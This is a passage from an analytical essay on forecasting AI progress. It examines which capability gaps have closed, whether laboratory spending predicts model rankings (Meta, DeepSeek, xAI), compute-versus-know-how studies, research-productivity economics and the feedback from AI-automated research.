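The main gaps on the 2025 lists have had different fates, and different things seem to have caused the improvements:

| Gap | State in late 2026 | Main cause of any improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Open | Products work around it with notes |
| Data efficiency | Open | Little clear improvement |
| Learning from video | Unsettled | No clear trend |
| Spatial reasoning | Reduced | General training and specialized methods |
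| Unfamiliar puzzles and games | Nearly solved on ARC-AGI | Better models and harnesses |
| Long tasks and planning | Reduced, mostly in software | General scaling and training |
| Reliability and hallucinations | Reduced in some models | Training that discourages guessing |
| Hard-to-check and messy work | Open | Better measurement, mostly |
| Original insight | Reduced in mathematics | Training to reason |
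| Hearing and speed | Unsettled | No comparable scores |

Researchers sometimes solve a problem by working on it directly. An early example is convolution, a network design that lets a system recognize an object wherever it appears in an image. Marcus accepted that convolution solved this problem but noted that it did not give networks a general ability to handle new situations. A recent example is HoliWorld-VL-4B, which is much smaller than GPT-5 but could compete with it on one kind of task.

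General scaling and training have reduced many other problems at once. Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the progress on AISI's limitations to more compute, both for training models and for running them. This favors the funding view, because a forecaster could have predicted improvement on many problems from one common cause, without knowing which would be solved first. But better training methods also contributed, so these results don't show that spending alone was responsible.

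In other cases, people solve the listed problem and then notice another that it had hidden. This is a more serious problem for forecasts based on lists. If AGI arrives only when its last missing part does, a list can give a date only if it includes that part. Forecasts based on compute have a related weakness, since nobody knows how much effective compute would supply every part, but they don't require anyone to name the parts in advance.

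### New gaps behind the old ones

Newman made the best-known version of this argument in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*. He thinks engineers discover some problems only gradually. They can't put a self-driving car on real roads until it can stay in its lane, so they don't find out until then that it has trouble with windblown trash. The car has to drive many more miles before it encounters fire crews, or people who put traffic cones on its hood to confuse it. It can improve enormously while its developers' estimate of the remaining work keeps growing.

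Medicine has followed a similar course. Researchers found drugs that attacked cancer cells, then learned that a drug could work for one patient and fail for another because cancer is many diseases. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would need to think to play chess, but learned that it didn't when they built one that could play. Newman concludes that forecasts based on what AI can already do will tend to be too optimistic.

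Suppose that solving one problem reveals r new ones on average, and that r is less than 1. A list of n problems then leads to an expected total of:

**total problems = n / (1 − r)**

If each solved problem reveals r new ones on average, a list of six grows to an expected total of 12 when r is 0.5 and 30 when r is 0.8. If r is one or more, the expected total has no limit. Nobody has measured r for AI, so these numbers only illustrate how far an incomplete list can understate the total. The time needed also depends on how long each problem takes, and 30 problems that take a few months each could be solved sooner than six that take a decade each.

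Critics of AI 2027 raised the same objection to its list of gaps between benchmark success and a superhuman coder. They argued that people are poor judges of which abilities a task needs, so forecasters discover more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. They also noted the list left out the ability to invent new ideas. The forecasters accepted the warning from chess, but thought it had been more obvious that solving most earlier benchmarks would not be enough. They also doubted that a superhuman coder needed much of the missing ability.

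Their reply is reasonable for a narrow target such as coding, where engineers know a lot about what the job involves, but it is weaker for AGI. Newman also allows that a specific application may arrive surprisingly early because it turns out not to need general intelligence.

Newman's example of a newly noticed gap is less convincing. At the launch of GPT-5, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would come when AI could learn continuously, and Newman had never heard him mention that gap before. But Cremer and Whittlestone had already identified it in 2021, when they put flexible memory on their map partly because they thought it would make continual learning possible.

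The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that most leading models scored below the average three-year-old on basic visual tasks such as counting hidden blocks. Only Gemini 3 Pro consistently beat the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds. Few people would have listed counting blocks as an obstacle for systems that can do advanced mathematics. Still, nobody has shown that AI needs to match children on every such task before it can do most jobs.

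### Panels and benchmark scores

Expert panels have tended to underestimate the pace of benchmark progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Ajeya Cotra also thought, within weeks of making her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering, that they were too conservative, and o3 surprised Bengio.

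The institute's panel nevertheless expects AGI quite late. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A panel's underestimates of benchmark progress are some reason to move its AGI dates earlier, but how much earlier is unclear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI progress is outpacing the tests meant to measure it. If solving a benchmark mostly reveals another missing ability, a panel could expect test scores to rise far too slowly and still be about right on AGI. If the remaining abilities improve together with further training, its AGI dates are probably too late as well.

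## Laboratories with similar money and different results

Spending does not by itself determine how good a laboratory's models are. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have the largest capital budgets, but in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Meta came third, followed by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and Alphabet's Google in seventh place. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft was in the top seven.

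Capital spending is a crude measure of a laboratory's resources, because Amazon and Microsoft rent much of their compute to other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Following one laboratory whose spending rose sharply is more informative, and Meta is the clearest case.

### Meta's hiring drive

Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. Meta (2026) expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, roughly 3.6 times the 2024 figure. Some of that spending has little to do with language models. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a meaningful share of Meta's AI compute goes to recommending content and generating ads.

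Lack of money doesn't explain the failure of Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that critics widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud. Meta later admitted that it had raised some of its published benchmark scores by using versions tuned for particular tasks, which did better than the version it released to the public.

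In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By the end of that month Meta had reportedly recruited at least 14 researchers from rivals, mostly OpenAI.

How much Meta paid them is in dispute. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) cites reports that one engineer, Andrew Tulloch, received a package worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta has disputed press accounts of that offer. Sam Altman has spoken of signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but his company was losing staff to Meta. Even the $1.5 billion package would come to $250 million a year, which is about 0.2% of Meta's capital spending in 2026 and far less than it spends on data centers.

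Meta also lost people during the reorganization. It cut about 600 jobs in research and AI infrastructure in October 2025. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for 12 years, left the next month after Meta asked him to report to Wang. He recruited almost all of his new company's founding team from Meta's research staff.

### What Meta got, and when

Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, in April 2026. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages scores on tests of subjects such as coding, science and office work. Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two Llama 4 models tested, had scored 18. Only three models beat Muse Spark, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap in a single release.

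That was probably too generous. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index and gave the most weight to office tasks that can take up to 250 steps. On the new tests Muse Spark scored 43, eight points below GPT-5.4, one of the three models that had beaten it in April. Kan and colleagues thought Muse Spark also trailed two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks.

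Later releases narrowed the gap. The scores for July to September come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and those for October from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*:

| Month in 2026 | Meta's best model | Score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
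| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |

The scores are comparable only within each row, because Artificial Analysis kept changing its tests and grading. The September score is for a version that only Meta's partners could use, and the public version scored one point lower.

Meta produced a credible model about ten months after the Scale AI deal and came within two points of the leader after sixteen. It has not taken first place. Muse Wonder Full ranked second in October, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held second place by mid-November.

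Meta made other changes besides hiring new researchers. Muse Spark was its first reasoning model, so part of the jump from 18 to 52 came from adopting a method that OpenAI had introduced in 2024. According to Kan and colleagues, Meta announced in late May that about 3,000 engineers would create training tasks full-time. It also trained Muse Wonder at its new Prometheus data center. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full handles unfamiliar tasks better than its score on familiar ones would predict, and attributes this to its larger base model.

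Meta also claims that its new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, much of what it bought was know-how. But this is Meta's own estimate, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the new staff from that of the chips and data.

Other developers reached similar scores with far less money. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 both scored 51, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57. Meta's spending may have been a reliable way to catch up, but it was not the only way.

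Still, one forecast based on Meta's resources did well. In July Kan and colleagues judged that Meta was on course to have world-class data, researchers and compute, and thought it could very possibly overtake Google within six months. Meta was ahead of Google in the September ranking, and in October its Muse Wonder Full scored 56, against 53 for Google's new Gemini 4 Argon. Kan and colleagues also expected Meta to need until the end of the year, at best, to match Anthropic and OpenAI, and it came close to matching them somewhat sooner. This is good evidence that inputs can sometimes predict a laboratory's rank, though it is only one forecast.

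### DeepSeek's cheap final run

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of success with little money. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Meta had used about 11 times as many hours, 30.84 million, on the more powerful H100 for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier.

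Most of the saving came from the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, an approach called mixture of experts. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which takes about 11 times as much computation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster.

DeepSeek estimated that the run cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. According to its technical report, this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the company's own chips. If the final run used as small a share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole effort would have used the equivalent of 12 to 23 million chip-hours.

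The Llama figure also covers only the final run, so the 11-fold difference is a fair comparison. But a newcomer would have to spend more than $5.6 million to build such a model. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale, so a much poorer laboratory might not have been able to develop them.

DeepSeek no longer leads even among open-weight developers. In Artificial Analysis's September results, its V4 Pro scored 36, while at least four other open-weight models scored 40 or more. The best closed models scored 53. DeepSeek may have fallen behind because rivals could copy the methods it published, or because it had too few chips, but the scores don't show which mattered more.

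### Fast building at xAI and the open-weight lag

xAI is a better test of whether building quickly is enough. It built its Colossus data center unusually fast, but has not turned that into a lasting lead. Its Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July, six points behind the leader. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in September, five points behind.

xAI also rents out much of its capacity. Kan and colleagues put its sales of computing power to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. Anthropic had the top model in September, so some of xAI's spending has probably helped a competitor stay ahead of it. A forecaster who predicted each company's rank from its data center spending would credit that compute to xAI rather than to the companies using it.

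The extra money of the richest laboratories does not seem to buy a large advantage. Many open-weight models come from developers with less compute, yet Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by only about three months on average. In July 2026 the lag was even shorter by one measure. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 57, which placed it third overall. The first closed model to score that high on the same tests was apparently Claude Fable 5, about five weeks earlier.

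These lags depend on release dates. Companies can use a model internally for months before they release it, so the true lag may be longer. The lags also depend on the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 8 to 10 points behind Claude Opus 5 in August, but 15 points behind it after Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in September. Open-weight developers may be closer to the leaders on familiar benchmarks than on new kinds of work.

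Model size is an equally poor guide to rank. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point less than DeepSeek V4 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). DeepSeek's model has about 63 times as many parameters.

### Scale and know-how in 809 models

A larger sample can show how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from a developer's private methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing. Their model is:

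**ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect**

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The company effect measures how much better or worse a developer does than others with the same compute in the same period, and the model effect is whatever remains.

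Mertens and colleagues estimate b at 0.79. Ten times as much compute would therefore raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in scores across all models, and 45% among major developers. Company effects explain 14–18% of the variation in those two samples.

To see what drove the best models, the researchers compared Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the first period, with GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the last:

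| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company know-how | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

By this estimate, more compute was enough to account for the whole improvement. But the result depends on an unofficial estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, or roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025, and b stayed the same, compute would contribute about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, still the largest share, and the strange negative model effect would almost disappear. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that unofficial source, scale remained the main cause of improvement at the frontier.

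Company know-how matters more for small models. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with shared progress and company know-how contributing about equally. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a model with 15 billion parameters, and Minitron's compute figure appears to exclude the training of that larger model.

A company's apparent skill at using compute depends heavily on which of its models researchers count. In the full sample, the estimated company effects imply that Meta used compute about twice as efficiently as DeepSeek. Among the larger models from major developers, they imply that DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient as Meta, which is much closer to the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B.

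Models from the same company also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After accounting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the difference was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained particular models for mathematics.

The study excludes reasoning models because the researchers had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, frontier progress appeared to depend somewhat less on scale. The sample also ends before Meta's hiring drive, so the study can't show the effect of that spending.

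### Why rank is harder to predict than the field's pace

These results help explain how money can drive progress across the field and still be a poor predictor of which company will lead. Leading laboratories all have enormous amounts of compute, so differences in method can easily outweigh differences in budget.

The estimates from Mertens and colleagues give a rough idea of the odds. Suppose two laboratories each release one model in the same period and have equally good know-how on average. If the model effects follow a bell curve with the spread the researchers found, the chance that the laboratory with more compute has the better model is:

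| Compute advantage | Chance of the better model |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 55% |
| 2 times | 63% |
| 10 times | 87% |

Real laboratories train several models and promote the best one, which reduces the role of luck. The spread also includes small models built for special purposes. The true chances are therefore probably higher, but a 30% larger budget would still be weak evidence of which laboratory will be ahead.

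If every laboratory's compute grew tenfold, all their scores should rise, and a forecaster could predict that rise without knowing which laboratory would lead. In early June 2026 only two laboratories had a model scoring above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, and by mid-July six did. The top three models came from three different laboratories and were within three points of one another.

Ideas and staff also move between companies. Meta adopted reasoning after OpenAI showed that it worked, and used a mixture-of-experts design in Llama 4 after DeepSeek succeeded with one. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025. Most of the team that this money helped assemble now works for competitors, after five founding members left for Meta, three for OpenAI and one for xAI.

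A company that doubles its pay offers may rise in the ranking by hiring researchers from its rivals. This raises total spending on AI without adding researchers to the field. Large pay packages are therefore useful for forecasting Meta's rank, but they should get much less weight than new chips or newly trained researchers in a forecast of the field's pace.

Meta, DeepSeek and xAI are also a biased sample, because they are well known for how their spending turned out. Few people would discuss the cost of DeepSeek-V3 if the model had been bad, and people rarely discuss laboratories that spent little and failed. A fairer test would list every laboratory with a given amount of compute in January 2025, including those that later gave up, and compare their models two years later. Mertens and colleagues don't rely on a few famous cases, but their data include only released models, so they can't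 count spending that never led to a release.

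## Whether more research money solves hard problems sooner

Nobody has measured how much sooner researchers would solve continual learning, or any similar problem in AI, if they had more money. The evidence comes from other fields, experiments on how AI methods improve, and past large research programs.

### More researchers for the same progress

Economists have studied how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), they start from a simple equation:

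**growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers**

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Chip density has kept doubling at that pace, but each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the productivity of chip research must have fallen about 18-fold.

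In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues counted researchers indirectly, by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. On that measure, research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, halving about every ten years. Their estimates of the total fall ranged from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on which companies and kinds of research they included. They found declines almost everywhere else they looked. Research effort on corn seed, for example, rose 23-fold in 40 years while growth in yields slowed.

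The extra researchers sped up chip progress enormously, even though each achieved less than researchers had in 1971, so the fall in productivity does not prove that money is a weak guide. Bloom and colleagues use the same kind of equation as the time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues, with researchers in place of experimental compute and λ set to 1. They estimate β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy as a whole. The equation implies that if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, chips in 2014 would have been about 1,000 times as dense as in 1971. Chips actually reached that density around 1991, 23 years earlier, and by 2014 they were about 3 million times as dense as in 1971.

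For forecasters, the growth of research funding matters more than its level. If AI companies held their research budgets steady at a record high, progress should gradually slow.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether ideas are getting harder to find. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, so the next doubling adds far more than the first did. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but people who extrapolate AI trends usually expect exponential growth too, so they still need to ask how much research that growth requires.

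Researchers either solve a named problem or they don't, so new drugs are a closer comparison. Between 1970 and 2014, drug research effort rose about 9-fold and research productivity fell 5-fold, so the number of approvals a year rose about 1.8-fold. If only money changed, the research elasticity was a little over a quarter, and doubling research inputs would shorten the wait for a discovery by about 17%. This estimate is very rough and depends on the end date, because productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 before partly recovering.

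### What the published estimates measure

In AI, researchers have mostly estimated the return to research instead, the ratio λ/β in the time-horizon model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

Knowing the return to research isn't enough to work out the research elasticity. When a laboratory doubles its research inputs once, the elasticity determines how much progress speeds up at first. The speedup then fades as ideas get harder to find. The return combines both effects, so a high elasticity can give the same return as a low one if ideas get harder to find more quickly.

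Many models simply assume an elasticity. Bloom and colleagues use 1 and check their results with 0.75. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. He models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lengthens from 18 months to 22.1 if laboratories halve the share of compute they give to research.

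With an elasticity of 1, Gan's formula would give 23.4 months, only slightly longer. The elasticity makes little difference because compute doubles every six months in his model, so laboratories soon make up for the smaller share. While inputs grow that quickly, a forecaster may learn more by asking how long the growth will last than by estimating the elasticity precisely.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

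Money for compute could also make research more productive. Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, distinguishes methods that help models of any size from methods that help only when developers use a lot of compute. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, speeds up training for small and large models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, showed little benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019 but became important as models grew.

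Josephson's team tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Together, three methods that work at any size cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 3.5. By comparison, he estimates that the transformer's gain is 10 to 50 times at large scale. He thinks methods that depend on compute may account for 99% of all past gains. But his team tested only one model size, so the experiment could not show whether a method's benefit grows with scale. His classification of methods relies heavily on earlier papers.

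In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested models of different sizes to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested increased efficiency less than 10-fold.

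They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues explain a gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 |
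| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6 |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. A developer still using only 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of a 2023 compute budget, might have gained only 20-fold overall. That is about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold for developers whose compute budgets kept growing.

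If a spending freeze slowed algorithmic progress from 3-fold a year to 1.3-fold, and chips kept improving 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would grow only 1.8-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since developers would freeze their compute far above 10¹⁶ FLOP. But a forecast in which algorithmic progress continues at its old rate after a freeze is probably too optimistic.

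The evidence for this is still weak. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold gain depends on a long extrapolation. The study also covers innovations only up to 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, considered whether better methods had changed how steeply loss falls with model size and data, and found the effect negligible. That analysis used results from published models, whose compute grew while their methods improved, so the two causes are hard to separate. Even a small controlled experiment is better suited to the question.

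Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose developers keep making larger transformers that use a mixture of experts. Their algorithmic advantage appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when compared with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM comparison could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even in years when nobody invented a new algorithm.

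These results partly support both sides. Most of the gain required money for compute, but it also required someone to invent the transformer. Money may also help with invention, if a promising method looks useless until researchers test it on a large model. Tom Davidson doubts that the need for large tests is a serious obstacle, because researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips.

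### Are researchers or experiments scarcer?

A laboratory with more money can hire people or buy compute for experiments. If people can replace compute, a shortage of chips matters less. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily laboratories can substitute one for the other, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

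Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and laboratories used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated from this that the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58. A value above 1 means that the two can replace each other fairly easily.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. As those models grow, each experiment becomes more expensive, even though compute gets cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to about zero, which means extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

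If researchers and compute contribute equally at first, and a laboratory then gets 100 times as many researchers but no more compute, its effective research effort would rise about 35-fold on the first estimate and not at all on the second.

The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. Until laboratories publish better data, forecasters can't tell how much hiring more researchers would help during a chip shortage.

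### Four large research programs

Past programs give a broader idea of what money can do:

| Program | Money | Technical goals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | About $400 million | Parallel computers that could reason, converse and translate | Working parallel machines with little practical use |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | A self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for naval battle planning | A slow vehicle, some useful software and better parallel computers |
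| Driverless cars, since 2009 | Tens of billions of dollars, mostly private | Cars that need no human driver | Commercial services in some cities, years later than companies expected |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | The sequence of about 3 billion letters of human DNA | About 92% of the sequence, two years early |

The Fifth Generation project relied on logic programming, in which a computer derives conclusions from facts and rules that people have written. Engineers built the specialized computers the project required. But faster logical reasoning did not enable computers to use ordinary language well, and general-purpose computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted the specialized ones.

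The US defense research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing program partly in response to Japan. In 1985 the program's self-driving vehicle followed a road for about a kilometer at 3 kilometers an hour. DARPA cut back the vehicle work later that decade.

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course fastest. No vehicle got eight miles. The next year DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The prizes probably attracted talented teams, but the teams also had computer chips about 1,000 times as dense as those of 1985, if density doubled every two years. The rest of the computer industry therefore later supplied much of what DARPA had lacked in the 1980s.

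Google started its driverless car project in 2009. Three years later, its co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to the cars within five years. The project became Waymo, which opened rides without a human driver to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and by 2025 provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. General Motors spent over $10 billion on a rival, Cruise, before giving up on robotaxis in 2024. Money allowed Waymo to keep working through years of unexpected difficulties, but a forecaster could not have predicted from either company's budget when, or whether, its cars would be ready.

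More money helped the Human Genome Project because scientists had known how to read DNA since the 1970s and mainly needed to do it faster and more cheaply. Laboratories could divide up the genome and buy more machines to sequence more of it, and anyone could measure their progress by counting the letters they had read.

Even the Human Genome Project left the hardest parts of the genome unsequenced. Its definition of success excluded repetitive stretches of DNA that the methods of the time could not read reliably. Researchers didn't publish a complete sequence until 2022, 19 years after the project ended.

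The clearest difference between the Human Genome Project and the two computing programs is that the genome researchers already had a method that worked. Continual learning looks more like the computing programs, because nobody has shown that any current method can keep a model learning usefully through months of work. AI companies have a better chance than the Fifth Generation project had, because they can test many methods instead of committing to one.

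Four programs are too few to establish a rule, and they are a biased sample for the same reason that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI are. Governments also tend to approve large projects that experts already think are feasible, which makes money look more effective than it is. No one can know when Waymo would have succeeded with half the budget.

### When money buys AI researchers

Training a human researcher takes years. If AI can do research, a company can add researchers as quickly as it can buy or rent the chips to run them. The elasticity could then rise, because funding would produce research with much less delay.

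Companies report that AI already does much of this work. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Anthropic also says the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, although its own models made the ratings. Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its work on code and technical design.

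OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This shows that OpenAI is willing to divert compute from other research uses to AI labor, but not how much faster research became as a result.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI's contribution to research would become a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or chips. They estimate that a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI methods adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that gain raises research effort by about 1%. With a return to research of 1, this leads to another 1% gain in efficiency, and so on. The acceleration sustains itself only if each point raises research productivity by more than 15%.

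They estimate that each point on the index has recently added about 9%. The figure comes from the 4-fold speedup that Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026, after the index had risen 16 points. At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency would lead to further gains of 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could more than double the long-run effect of extra research money.

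The employees probably overestimated that speedup, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A 2-fold speedup over 16 points would be about 4% a point, and a 1% gain would then lead to a total gain of about 1.4%. Research also requires experiments, which AI labor doesn't replace. If labor makes up a third of research spending, making it four times as productive over those 16 points would raise total research effort by only about 3% a point.

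Other assumptions favor an acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If the return is 1.9, each point would need to add only about 8%, less than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. But if AI labor is making research effort grow much faster than 3-fold a year, and methods aren't improving faster to match, the return may be below 1. The case for an imminent acceleration therefore depends on choosing favorable values for several uncertain numbers, although AI's contribution probably grows as models improve.

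Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, take the possibility very seriously. They calculate that if AI fully automated research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. They also describe possible obstacles, including tasks that AI can't automate and shortages of compute and data. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 sometimes can't solve research debugging problems that experienced people can.

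AI might also speed up only some kinds of research. It does best when a computer can quickly check the result, such as whether a rewritten program runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such gains can run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. AI could therefore produce a burst of better algorithms without finding a way for AI systems to learn from experience after deployment. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a system built for narrow research could find such a method while trying to improve its benchmark scores.

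Some research takes time. Training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a test of continual learning requires a model to improve over three months in an office job, a richer laboratory can run thousands of tests at once, but it must still wait three months for the results before designing the next round.
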